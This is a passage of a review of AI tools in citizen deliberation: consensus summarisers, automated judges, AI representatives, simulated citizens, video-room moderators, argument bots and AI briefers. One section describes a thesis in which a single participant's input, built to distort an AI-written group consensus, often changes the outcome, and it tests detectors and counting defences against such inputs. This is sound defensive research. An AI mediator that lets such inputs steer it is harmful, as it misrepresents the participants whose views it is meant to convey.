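The process produces 111 statements, each based on only ten short texts. A resident can read the nine other opinions at the table, check whether the table's statement is fair, and then trace it through the cluster's statement to the final one. This means reading about 30 short texts instead of 1,000. The resident can also see at which stage an opinion was lost. Wu and colleagues used a similar method in 2021 to summarise whole books in stages, with a version of GPT-3 that could take in only about 1,500 words at a time.

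Nobody has tested the scheme with 1,000 people, and summarising in layers can lose a concern that many participants share. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents depend on a small clinic that the hospital plan would close. Random seating puts about one of them at each table of ten. If the table statements cover only what several members share, they will leave out the clinic in the first round, although a tenth of the participants raised it. A single summary of all 1,000 opinions would have had 100 mentions of the clinic to draw on.

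Uneven seating can do the opposite. If every layer followed its majority, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000, could determine the final statement. This is an extreme case, because the Habermas Machine looks for broad endorsement, but it's a good reason to assign tables by lottery. Reporting counts with each summary ("one of our ten members objects to closing the clinic") would also help, because someone could then add them up.

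Tessler and colleagues also suggest having an AI system criticise the summary to help human reviewers. They cite a 2022 experiment in which people with this kind of help found more flaws in summaries.

### DeliberationBank and its automatic judge

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports an attempt to measure how well language models summarise opinions, using a dataset called DeliberationBank. The researchers asked 3,000 Americans to write an opinion, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open, such as how to improve tipping or how AI had changed the person's life. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of different-sized batches of these opinions.

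Next, 4,500 other people each wrote their own opinion and graded a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their view, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

The models hadn't summarised the graders' own opinions, so the grades for representation show whether a summary of other people's opinions happened to cover the grader's view. A panel member wants to know something related but different, which is whether the model dropped something the member told it.

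Human grading is slow, so developers often have another language model do it. The researchers gave language models the same 900 test cases as the human graders. No model's grades had a correlation above 0.4 with the human grades on any scale, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship.

They then trained a much smaller model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the human judgments. Given a question, one person's opinion and a summary, it predicts the four grades that person would give the summary. Averaged over the scales, its correlation with human grades was about 0.48, compared with roughly 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. It was also more than 200 times faster than most of the general-purpose models.

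This improvement is a good reason to train judges on human grades instead of trusting a chatbot's opinion. But 0.48 leaves most of the variation in people's grades unexplained. Some of it may be unexplainable, because only one person graded each case and another person with similar views might have graded it differently.

A judge that is poor on single cases could still rank summarisers well, since errors average out, but the evidence on this is thin. On representation, DeliberationJudge's ranking of the five models had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking, and a random ordering would do at least that well about one time in six. DeliberationJudge did better on the other three scales.

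The researchers used DeliberationJudge to compare 18 language models. With scores converted back to the five-point scale, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini, averaged about 4.0 and the worst, a tiny Qwen model, about 3.4. All of these models are now old. Newer ones may well write better summaries, but the narrow spread suggests that a stronger model would raise these grades only modestly. DeliberationJudge may also be unable to detect the difference, since a model trained to predict noisy grades tends to give middling ones.

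Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that the models fail to make use of larger batches. It could also be that 100 opinions on tipping already contain nearly everything people think about it. Both could be true. If 100 opinions are enough, a summary of 1,000 opinions on the hospital plan loses little, but if the models fail to use some of the opinions they receive, those of the clinic's patients may be among the ones left out.

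### Whose views the summaries missed

To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on President Trump's tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They identified these minority opinions in two ways. They asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and they used software to flag texts whose meaning was unusual compared with others on the same side or theme.

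By either method, minority opinions generally got lower scores for representation. For people who considered themselves in the minority, the gap was as large as 0.08 on the judge's 0-to-1 scale for the tariff question and about 0.02 for the AI question. When the researchers applied the software to all ten original questions, the gap averaged 0.036, or about 0.3 of a point on the five-point scale, and was similar for all 18 models. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed a gap of only 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

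The two methods picked out almost entirely different people. Many of those who felt they were in the minority held fairly common views but expressed them with little confidence. One, for example, wasn't sure about tariffs and wanted more data. The software flagged people like one who uses AI to help brew kombucha. A good summary of how AI has changed people's lives can probably omit that kind of detail, but it should include unusual arguments that might change other people's minds. The software can't distinguish between the two.

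The average gap is small, and part of it may be harmless. It also comes from DeliberationJudge's predictions, not from the people whose views were at stake, and those predictions may be less accurate for unusual opinions. Still, the pattern fits other research. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, note that minority views are often scarce both in the text that models learn from and in the summaries they write. They want summaries to reflect how opinion is distributed.

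The comparisons in DeliberationBank are between opinions, not between age, ethnic or income groups, so an organiser can't use them to find out whether a summary neglects older people or recent migrants. To do that, the organiser would have to ask participants for demographic details and then check the summary against each group's contributions.

One remedy is to let participants critique the draft summary, which gave minorities more weight in the Habermas Machine's statements. DeliberationBank tests a single draft, without a round of critiques. A consultation could publish its draft, ask participants what it left out and revise it, which would cost little compared with collecting the opinions.

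### When one participant tries to distort the result

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) examines what happens when one participant is insincere. The thesis takes groups of about five from DeepMind's 2023 experiment and replaces one member's opinion with an input meant to distort the AI-written consensus. It then checks whether the consensus keeps its original position on the proposal, which can be support, opposition or no clear side.

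With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, a single such input changed the outcome in 57.9% of cases. For all seven models in the study, groups without a clear majority were the most vulnerable. A mediator is also most useful when a group is evenly divided.

Gudiño-Rosero then added defences one at a time:

| Defence | Cases in which the outcome changed |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A detector that removes suspicious inputs | 47.7% |
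| Also converting each opinion into a position and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| Also training the model to count positions before writing | 20.2% |

The detector caught more than 99% of the distorting inputs and removed no genuine opinions, yet the outcome still changed in almost half of cases. This is probably because the model was bad at working out what the majority thought, even when nobody was interfering. Teaching it to count helped the most. But the full set of defences also changed about 15% of the statements that nobody had tampered with.

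These models are far weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, and Gudiño-Rosero didn't test whether the best ones resist better. In the tests, one model also wrote the consensus directly. The members didn't vote on it, and they might have rejected a statement that contradicted most of them. But the thesis covers only a narrow range of inputs, and it warns that people will design new ones to get past any published detector. It suggests building consensus from local statements, as in Tessler and colleagues' layers, so that one distorted input directly affects only one table out of 100.

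### From summarising people to standing in for them

An AI representative writes opinions on people's behalf instead of summarising what they have said. On the Habermolt website, an agent keeps notes on its user. At regular intervals it looks through the open deliberations and writes an opinion in each one for which it judges its notes sufficient. Low and colleagues counted 2,404 opinions from 159 agents, or about 15 per agent, which is more than most people would write for public consultations themselves.

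A weekly email shows users the action by their agent that another model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. This safeguard has done little so far because few users revise an opinion. A correction usually updates the agent's notes, and so its future opinions, but doesn't fix the same mistake in other deliberations the agent has already joined. The platform also can't distinguish a user fixing an agent's error from one who has changed their mind.

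Agents with longer notes didn't write more distinctive opinions. If anything, their opinions were slightly more alike. Interviewing users on each topic did produce more varied opinions, but it requires much of the effort the agent was supposed to save.

Accuracy also differs between people. In another part of the thesis, Gudiño-Rosero trained models on Brazilians' choices between pairs of policies from the 2022 presidential election. The models correctly predicted about 70 to 77% of choices they hadn't seen, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also more accurate than assuming that people always prefer their own side's policies. But they were more accurate for participants who were younger, liberal or college-educated, so a panel of these models would represent everyone else less reliably.

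Using simulated citizens replaces real people with a model's predictions of their views. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six current language models the profiles of 640 invented Koreans and asked the models questions from two national surveys. The models' answers differed from the public's by 23 to 31 percentage points on average. In the main model, GPT-6-sol, differences between demographic groups went in the right direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and in the wrong direction in 51. Simulated people of the same sex, age, education and region also gave far more similar answers than real people who share those traits.

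The researchers then simulated a real deliberative poll. In 2017 a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The researchers took 498 people from the survey that preceded the panel, matched to the panel's mix of sex, age and initial opinion. For each of them they built an agent from the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and discussed them in groups of six. This was the share in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side:

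| Stage | Real panel | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 29% to 89% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34% to 63% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 31% to 49% |

The real panel favoured resuming construction throughout, but all six simulations ended with a majority for stopping it. However, the models gave the real result correctly when the researchers asked them directly.

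Discussion between the agents wasn't the main reason they changed their minds. When the researchers stopped agents from seeing what the others wrote, the final shares differed by at most 9 points. Agents were also less likely to accept an argument when it was labelled as another participant's than when it had no label. A transcript can look thoughtful because agents respond to each other and revise their positions, even though they would have made much the same revisions alone.

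The simulation was much less detailed than the real event, in which people spent three days with experts and moderators. The agents had only five facts about each person, and the models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. A more detailed simulation might come closer to the real results. But a company offering a synthetic population would have to show that its version does, preferably by predicting the results of a panel that hasn't met yet.

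Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated discussions to collect arguments. Over three rounds, their agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. Before the hospital panel meets, its organisers could run such a discussion to look for objections missing from the planner's briefing. It is unknown whether the simulated objections would include those of real patients, because the surveys available to the researchers recorded people's opinions but not their arguments.

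## AI moderators in live discussion

Members of real panels talk to one another, and software can now do much of the work of running their discussions. The main example is the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, a video-meeting system that the Chilean Senate used in 2021. Its developers call the facilitating software an automated moderator. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, count over 30,000 participants between 2018 and 2025. Unlike the Habermas Machine, the platform does not write a group statement, and it leaves the arguing to the participants.

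### How the Stanford platform runs a discussion

The software sorts people into video rooms of roughly ten, which all work through the same agenda. Gelauff, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, describe a typical session:

1. A video welcomes the participants and shows them how the buttons work, and they introduce themselves.
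2. The software opens an agenda item with a short recording and displays the main arguments for and against.
3. Anyone who wants to speak joins a queue that the whole room can see. Each turn lasts up to 45 seconds.
4. The room moves to the next item when a majority agrees to, or when time runs out.
5. After the last item, participants write questions for a panel of experts, rank and discuss them, and vote for two. The experts then answer questions in a joint session.

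Queues and timers need no AI. The platform uses language technology mainly to encourage quiet members and to detect abuse.

When a participant goes three minutes without asking to speak, a message appears on their screen. Some messages address the person by name, and others mention the argument on the agenda that the group seems to have discussed least. Only that participant sees the message, whereas a human facilitator usually has to call on a quiet member in front of the group.

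To test whether the messages work, the researchers had the software skip about 15% of them at random, then compared the 27,899 messages sent with the 5,222 skipped. People asked to speak within 30 seconds about 10% of the time after a message and 6% of the time after a skipped one, so about 25 messages produced one extra request. The first message to a person had the largest effect, and by the fourth the effect was gone.

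The extra contributions seem to be as good as the rest. The researchers had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, rate contributions on criteria such as examples, new ideas and links to what others had said. Among the 607 people who had spoken both with and without a message, the average ratings were almost identical. GPT-4's ratings are rough, and the researchers compared them with human ones on only 30 statements, but they would probably have shown a large drop in quality.

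Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020) describes how an early version handled abuse. The software transcribed what people said, and a Google tool scored the text for offensiveness. If the score was high enough, the software privately polled the listeners on whether the speaker was being offensive, and cut the speaker off for a few minutes if a majority said yes. A false alarm therefore couldn't silence anyone by itself, but listeners could still vote to silence someone whose views they disliked, though only after the software had flagged that person's words.

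Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2025) call the platform "AI-assisted" in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* because the discussion group makes decisions like these itself. Human staff also supervise the rooms and can step in.

### Comparisons with human moderators

The best comparison comes from the Citizens' Parliament, a weekend event in Finland. Researchers invited people from a random sample of 30,000 Finns, and 671 took part. The researchers randomly assigned them to meet in person with a human moderator, on Zoom with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform with the automated moderator. Groups of around ten discussed four citizens' initiatives on drug policy and fuel prices. Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues write in *Good deliberation regardless of mode?* that the event followed the model of a deliberative poll and that the procedures were otherwise the same across the three formats.

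Backström, Grönlund and colleagues report in *The Influence of Deliberative Mini-Public Participation on the Development of Civic Virtues* that all three settings produced similar opinion changes, learning and depolarisation. Support for legalising cannabis rose and support for lower fuel taxes fell. Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*, published by one of the organisers, reports that participants' experience of the discussions didn't differ much either, and that the automated version was considerably cheaper.

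This is good evidence that software can replace the moderator of a deliberative poll without changing the result much. But that moderator has a fairly small job, because the groups don't have to agree on anything. A facilitator in a citizens' assembly also helps people work through conflict and towards joint recommendations, which the trial didn't test. With roughly 220 people in each setting, the trial could also have been too small to detect modest differences. Gelauff and colleagues cite another randomised trial, in Nepal, where an audio-only version of the platform mostly matched in-person discussion.

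The Finnish trial also shows that a neutral moderator does little to guarantee an unbiased result. Opinion shifted the same way in every setting, and all the settings shared the same briefing and experts. If those had been slanted, replacing the human moderators with software would not have corrected the slant.

Fishkin and colleagues' large study of the platform had no human-moderated groups. In September 2021, 962 Americans discussed climate and energy policy in 104 small groups, while a separate sample of 661 people only filled in the surveys. The deliberators' opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, mostly towards doing more about climate change. On many issues, Republican support for action rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear plants. The researchers looked most closely at 27 questions on which at least 15% of each party had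 started at opposite extremes. On 22 of these, the deliberators moved significantly compared with the control group. Participants rated the platform at least as highly as people in other projects had rated human moderators, but those projects had different participants and topics.

Online deliberation can change people's views without bringing them closer together. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses two large online deliberative polls that Stanford ran with Meta across 32 countries. The researchers ranked people by their answers before and after. On more than nine in ten questions, the order changed more among deliberators than among people who only took the surveys. The deliberators' views converged on some issues and spread out on others.

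### Effects a year later

Fishkin and colleagues surveyed the Americans again in October 2022, shortly before the congressional elections, to find out whether deliberation had made people more likely to vote according to their policy views.

Taking part had no strong direct effect on which party people wanted to control Congress, but it seemed to strengthen the link between how important climate was to their vote and which party they preferred. Among people who gave climate the highest importance, deliberators were about 10% more likely than the control group to want Democratic control, while among those who gave it no importance, they were 23% less likely. The researchers found no such difference for crime or threats to democracy, which the groups had not discussed.

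This result is less secure than it looks. People rated the importance of climate a year after the event, and the event may have influenced those ratings. The deliberators who still thought climate unimportant after a weekend of discussing it were probably more sceptical than the controls who gave the same answer. Differences between these two groups may therefore partly reflect who was in them rather than the effect of the event.

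The researchers also tested whether deliberation had worked by increasing people's worry, strengthening their beliefs or improving their knowledge about climate change, measuring each in two ways. Five of the six measures showed an effect on how much climate mattered to people's vote, but only three showed an effect on which party they preferred. Any lasting effect is attributable to the whole event, not just to the automated moderator.

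### Bots that add missing arguments

Stanford's moderator mostly stays out of the substance of a discussion. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) built a bot that contributes to it, which they describe in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*. They tested the bot in discussions of whether AI should have a role in healthcare, a question close to the hospital panel's.

The researchers first surveyed 66 experts from politics, universities and civil society, and turned the answers into a list of arguments. Groups of four or five people then discussed the question in a text chat for ten minutes. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the chat with the list to find missing arguments. The bot picked one of these at random and posted it, introduced it with "Have you considered" and added a short explanation the researchers had written beforehand.

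They ran two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people. Some groups had no bot. In others it appeared under the name Alex, either as an ordinary participant or as a moderator, and in the second experiment some groups also saw a label saying that Alex was an AI. This was the average number of distinct arguments per group:

| How the bot appeared | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
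| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Participant | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Moderator | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| Participant, labelled as AI | not tested | 16.4 |
| Moderator, labelled as AI | not tested | 16.6 |

The bot broadened the discussion by only one or two arguments per group. It posted three arguments itself, and the researchers counted an argument when a participant responded to it. Much of the gain could therefore come from participants picking up the bot's suggestions. That would still be useful, since they might not otherwise have considered those arguments. In the second experiment, the number of arguments per participant rose significantly only when the bot appeared as a moderator, and the AI label made no significant difference.

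The researchers expected the bot to even out participation, but it had no effect on that. They also expected people to find the discussion more representative, but in the second experiment people rated it as less representative in three of the four versions with a bot. In all four, they felt they had less opportunity to participate. Perhaps three scripted interruptions in ten minutes are too many. Being told what a discussion has left out may also make it seem less complete.

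Choosing at random stops the bot from favouring some arguments on the list over others, but the bot still can't raise an objection that isn't on the list. The Stanford platform has the same limit, because its messages about neglected arguments draw on the agenda that the organisers prepared. If the hospital's planner supplied the list, a bot could bring up every argument on it that participants had missed and still never mention the clinic that the plan would close. Patients, staff and rival experts would also need to contribute to the list.

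*Consensus or Diversity?*, by Xia, Wang and colleagues, reports a small Dutch trial from 2026 that compared two AI facilitators, one that looked for agreement and one that added missing views. Both ran on the language model DeepSeek-V4. The first summarised the discussion, pointed out common ground and suggested compromises. The second used profiles based on a national climate survey of more than 12,000 people to look for a kind of person missing from the group. It showed the group a card describing this person, then raised objections from that point of view, with evidence.

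The participants were 16 master's students in four groups. Each group had two 15-minute text discussions, one with each facilitator. One discussion was about making homeowners improve their buildings' energy performance, and the other was about expanding wind power in the North Sea.

With the common-ground facilitator, two of the four groups moved further towards the side they had started on. With the facilitator that raised missing views, most groups' average position became more moderate. This seems to be because fewer students moved towards their group's initial position, as there was no significant difference in how many moved against it. Students thought this facilitator helped them understand the reasons behind other opinions and learn more, but it didn't increase their respect or empathy for people with different opinions.

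Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive, which is right for a study with only four groups. They also had no groups without an AI facilitator, so the common-ground facilitator may have pushed groups towards their starting side, or it may just have failed to prevent a shift that like-minded groups often make anyway. The concern is still reasonable, because in DeepMind's experiments with group statements the majority also grew more often than the minority.

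A panel could use both approaches at different stages. Raising missing objections is most useful while members are still learning about the plan, and finding common ground matters more once they start drafting recommendations.

### Who would decline the invitation

People have to agree to take part before any of this can help them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 adults in Germany to find out how AI affects this decision. They described 12 tasks in running a deliberation, such as summarising arguments, checking facts and detecting disruption. Each person read six of the descriptions, with three tasks randomly assigned to a human and three to an AI.

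People were less willing to take part in deliberation when AI facilitated it, and they expected it to be worse. This effect, which the researchers call the AI penalty, was largest among people who saw AI as risky and smaller among those who thought AI benefits society and those who tended to attribute human qualities to it. The researchers warn that attitudes to AI could create a new divide in who participates, one that cuts across education and social background.

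The survey measured expectations, and people who take part seem less bothered by AI moderators. The Finnish participants had similar experiences with human and automated moderators, and labelling Vuk and colleagues' bot as an AI made little difference to how many arguments people raised. These results don't show that the German respondents' wariness was mistaken or would fade with experience, because the people in the experiments had already agreed to join a discussion, and anyone put off by the idea of an AI moderator might not have been there. A better test would send invitations that differ only in whether a human or an AI will moderate, and compare acceptance rates.

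The penalty is a particular problem for a panel on AI. Suppose half the region's residents worry about AI, and that 4% of them and 6% of the other residents accept an invitation to a panel with an AI moderator. A panel of 100 would then have about 40 worried members, which would give a plan for AI-run hospitals an advantage from the start. The usual lottery, which balances age, gender and education, wouldn't correct this. The organisers would have to ask people about their attitudes to AI and balance those too.

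Meeting online also changes who can take part. Gelauff and colleagues point out that it helps people with caring duties or limited mobility, but can exclude those who lack digital skills or a quiet room. Paying for childcare or internet access can reduce some of these barriers.

A panel of 100 split into groups of six to eight needs only 13 to 17 facilitators, so the simplest option is to hire human facilitators.

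### Learning to deliberate by doing it

Some objections to AI moderators would remain even if everybody were happy to use one. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a DemocracyNext paper, that a panel's value lies partly in what its members learn to do. They list seven abilities that people build through practice and lose without it: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. By vulnerability they mean sharing feelings, tolerating conflict and taking in other people's experiences.

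For each ability, the paper distinguishes AI that strengthens it from AI that replaces it. If a language model turns a transcript into a list of themes and presents it to the group as "what you said", the members miss out on making sense of their own discussion. By contrast, the paper counts Revel's chatbot, which prompted people to reflect before a discussion, as strengthening self-reflection.

The paper objects to AI moderators that decide who speaks when and enforce rigid time limits regardless of context or emotion. Stanford's 45-second turns are open to this criticism. A member of the hospital panel describing how a parent died on a ward would be cut off at the limit like any other speaker, and would have to rejoin the queue. Ashish Goel, one of the platform's creators, acknowledged in 2020 that a human moderator can read body language and sense undercurrents that the software misses.

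But the platform also gives participants some practice in facilitation. They decide when they have discussed a topic enough, judge whether a speaker has behaved unacceptably, and choose the questions for the experts. Gelauff and colleagues say they want groups to take ownership of the conversation instead of relying on a moderator. A skilled human facilitator who handles everything might teach participants less about running a discussion.

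Tools can also be hard to classify. Chwalisz and colleagues approve of AI that raises perspectives the group has missed, but not of AI that "unilaterally" identifies gaps in the group's knowledge. Vuk and colleagues' bot arguably does both. Chwalisz and colleagues also object to replacing real people's testimony with that of simulated people. The Dutch facilitator's profile cards might be a decent substitute in a room of 16 students, but a citizen panel can usually find a real homeowner or patient to invite.

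The paper's central claim needs more evidence. Backström and colleagues write that research on whether panels improve civic skills and attitudes has had mixed results, and that these changes are less robust than changes of opinion. The Finnish surveys measured perspective-taking, political trust and people's sense of their own political influence before and after the event. Comparing the results across the three settings would show whether an automated moderator leaves people with less of these qualities.

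Enríquez and colleagues argue for using AI to reach many more people, provided it doesn't draw conclusions for them. The AI would prompt people to reflect, organise thousands of comments, and moderate discussions by checking civility and protecting equal participation. Each additional participant would mostly add computing costs, which keep falling. They agree with DemocracyNext that AI should support citizens' work without replacing it, and would keep language models away from formal decisions. They also accept that deliberation is slow for good reason, and want AI to make information easier to get while people still do the thinking.

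Their strongest point against DemocracyNext is that a citizens' assembly usually has 50 to 200 members, so almost nobody gets the practice it offers. A discussion with an automated moderator might teach each person less but do more good overall, because most participants would otherwise have had no discussion at all. Enríquez and colleagues also have a stake in the answer, since they help build deliberation.io, a platform with AI tools for public discussion that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab presents as a flagship project.

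It is sensible to bar AI from giving verdicts, but it can still steer a discussion through how it groups comments and which neglected arguments it mentions. Organisers would need to check these choices, for instance by publishing the full list of arguments and a record of which ones each group received.

With that safeguard, the region could hire human facilitators for the panel of 100, which meets for several days and has to write a recommendation, and offer automated discussions to the thousands of other residents who would use the hospitals.

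## AI answering a panel's questions: the Turku student panel and trials of learning

Panel members need someone to answer their questions, whoever runs the discussion. An AI briefer can answer everyone's questions at once, but this helps only if people learn from the answers and what they learn is relevant to their decision.

In April 2026, researchers at the University of Turku in Finland used an AI briefer in a working panel on AI.

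### Two hours on AI at university

When the university was updating its 2023 guidelines on AI, a group of its political scientists convened a panel of students, named Student Compass, to advise on them. The panel discussed how students should use AI in their studies and how the university should regulate it. *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies* (Kulha, Leino and colleagues, 2026) reports on the panel.

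The organisers invited all of the university's roughly 16,000 degree students and offered 80 euros for taking part, but only 680 volunteered. They had planned to draw lots, but because they expected dropouts, they invited every Finnish speaker who had signed up by the first deadline. They used a lottery only for the English-language groups and for later volunteers. The 470 students who took part were therefore largely self-selected. The organisers tried to balance the faculties, but business students made up 10% of the panel, compared with 17% of the university. They did not try to balance students' attitudes to AI.

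The students met on Zoom in 86 small groups, each with a trained human facilitator. They had received Finnish and international guidelines on AI in education beforehand. After introductions and open discussion, each group spent 20 minutes working out what it needed to know, and every member wrote down one question. The answers took 15 minutes. After a break, the group had an hour to discuss ideas, write preliminary recommendations and turn them into three joint recommendations with reasons. Groups aimed for consensus but could vote as a last resort.

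The question session was short. A group of six had two and a half minutes per question, including any follow-up.

An agent built on the university's own chatbot answered questions, as did human experts from across the university, and a language model helped develop the recommendations. The University of Turku's *Nearly 700 students expressed interest in the Student Compass study* reports that only some groups had the support of AI agents. Kulha and colleagues don't specify whether the agent replaced the human experts in those groups or answered alongside them, which matters a lot for interpreting the results.

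The groups produced 258 recommendations, three each. The organisers sent them all to the university with a summary in six messages: the university should set clear guidelines, offer training and provide good AI tools, everyone should disclose their use of AI, and AI should be used responsibly and should not replace students' own thinking. Students wanted the freedom to avoid generative AI unless it was central to a course, and they didn't want the university to accuse anyone of misconduct based only on an AI detector. The groups never voted on each other's recommendations, and the summary doesn't give the number of groups behind each message, so it shows which ideas recurred but not how many of the 470 participants agreed with them.

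On a scale from 0 to 10, students gave the event an average of 9.5 for respectful treatment, 9.4 for the facilitator's impartiality and 8.4 for the fairness of the drafting. These averages combine the groups with and without AI support, so they can't show whether the AI made any difference.

The choice of human experts is also a reason for caution. Some were members of the university's AI working group, which develops the guidelines. One of them, Elina Toivanen, also commented on the recommendations at their handover to the university's management in May. According to the University of Turku's *Clear guidelines and training on the use of AI* (2026), Vice Rector Tapio Salakoski was delighted at the handover that the recommendations were "very much in line with what we have already been doing". Students may simply want the same sensible things as staff, but they may also have been influenced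 by the working group members' answers to their questions. There was no comparison group that heard only from outsiders.

### What the experiment can identify

The panel was also a randomised experiment. Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, in *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, describe a two-by-two design with about 400 students. The researchers varied whether AI helped with learning and whether it helped to combine the members' viewpoints, which gives four conditions:

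| | People combine viewpoints without AI | AI helps combine viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| **People learn without AI** | No AI | AI as drafter only |
| **AI helps people learn** | AI as briefer only | AI as briefer and drafter |

The researchers can measure the effect of AI in learning by comparing everyone in the bottom row with everyone in the top row, and its effect in combining viewpoints by comparing the two columns. Both comparisons use the same students. The design can also show whether the two uses interact. For instance, students who had learned from an AI agent might rely more on AI wording later, which would show up only in the bottom right cell. Surveys before and after the discussion measure knowledge, attitudes and trust, and the later survey also includes questions about the quality of the discussion and its outcome.

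This separation is valuable because most earlier studies of AI in deliberation tested one role at a time or a whole package. The estimates have limited precision, though, because members of a group influence each other and so aren't fully independent observations. With around 40 groups on each side, a comparison of rows or columns could reliably detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. An interaction would have to be about twice that size to be detected as reliably.

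A second difficulty is that AI was both the tool and the topic. A student who got a poor answer from the agent learned something about AI from the experience, whatever the answer contained. If attitudes to AI differ between conditions, the cause could be the information or the experience of using the software. The hospital panel would have the same problem, unlike a panel on bus routes.

No results by condition appear to be public as of early December 2026. ECPR's *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Democratic Innovations* (2026) lists the paper on the programme of a political science conference on 11 September, but the paper's abstract names the outcomes without giving results for them. Kulha and colleagues say only that findings will follow. For now, the Turku study shows that an AI briefer can fit into a two-hour panel, but not whether students learned more from it than from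 a person.

A German project has so far left the same gap. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes a panel on democratic participation in a mid-sized town in North Rhine-Westphalia. Researchers filled a chatbot's database with what the experts had told the panel, and members could question the chatbot at any time. The University of Wuppertal presents it as an extra aid that replaces nobody. Limiting the chatbot to the experts' material makes its answers easier to check but also makes it repeat any slant in the choice of experts. Blank's abstract lists surveys, interviews and observation as methods but gives no findings.

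### Chatbots against search engines

The evidence on learning comes mostly from people using chatbots alone. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 1,147 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale. They then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, some with a chatbot and others with a search engine. Afterwards they rated all the statements again.

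Doing research made people more inclined to believe true statements and less inclined to believe false ones. The chatbot and the search engine worked about equally well, and chatbot users finished in 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search engine users.

The result is a little less exact than the paper's title suggests. In the researchers' model, the gain from researching a topic was 0.26, and using a chatbot added 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. So the chatbot could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to 50% more effective. The researchers argue that the difference is negligible because this interval contains the whole range of effects they had defined in advance as too small to matter. The usual test of equivalence instead requires the interval to lie inside that range. Still, a large difference in either direction is unlikely.

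A separate trial with 1,711 people found no change in this learning when the researchers told the chatbot to flatter or persuade users, though it tested only GPT-4o. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports two US experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety in which ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help and about as much as people using Google.

These models are old, and the chatbots in Luettgau and colleagues' study mostly lacked the web access that current ones have. Search engines have also changed, and many now put an AI summary above the links. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute, where many of the researchers work, adds that a model's behaviour can change with each release.

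The bigger limitation for a citizen panel is the subject matter. Thousands of independent pages discuss immigration, so people searching the web can find rival accounts, and a chatbot has learned from many of those pages. Members of the hospital panel would depend on the plan and whatever its planner had published.

### BallotBot and the voter guide

A California experiment comes closer to that situation because everyone worked from one official document. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher recruited 1,463 voters before the November 2024 election and assigned each of them one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties. Half could read the state's voter guide to their measure, and the other half could question a chatbot, also called BallotBot, that drew its answers from the same guide.

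Participants then took a quiz with their guide or chatbot open, earning 20 cents for each correct answer. Two questions were basic, with answers in the first page or two of the guide. The other three required reading further, into the official analysis or the arguments for and against.

| | Voter guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions answered correctly | 82% | 81% |
| In-depth questions answered correctly | 76% | 89% |
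| Time per basic question | 53 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Time per in-depth question | 68 seconds | 61 seconds |

The chatbot more than halved the error rate on in-depth questions. It did not help with basic ones, because a reader can find those answers at a glance.

Ash and colleagues also found that BallotBot users were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. Errors fell by almost the same proportion, so users may just have given fewer wrong answers, rather than become better at judging what they knew.

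The quiz measured how well people could find information, which isn't quite the same as understanding it. Participants pasted the quiz question into about a third of their messages to BallotBot. They also seem to have remembered little of the information. When 1,169 of them answered similar questions without help a week later, both groups got about 66% right. GPT-4 also rated the two groups' reasons for how they intended to vote as equally good.

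Some participants had gone back to their source during that week. Those who reopened BallotBot scored 9 percentage points higher on the second quiz than BallotBot users who hadn't. Those who reopened the guide didn't score significantly higher, but they gave better reasons for their votes. Participants chose whether to return, so the pattern may reflect differences between the people who did and those who didn't. It fits the idea that a chatbot is good for retrieving a fact and that reading the arguments in full is better for building a case. Panel members need to do both, and panels often meet over several weeks, so members should still have access to the briefer when they draft and vote.

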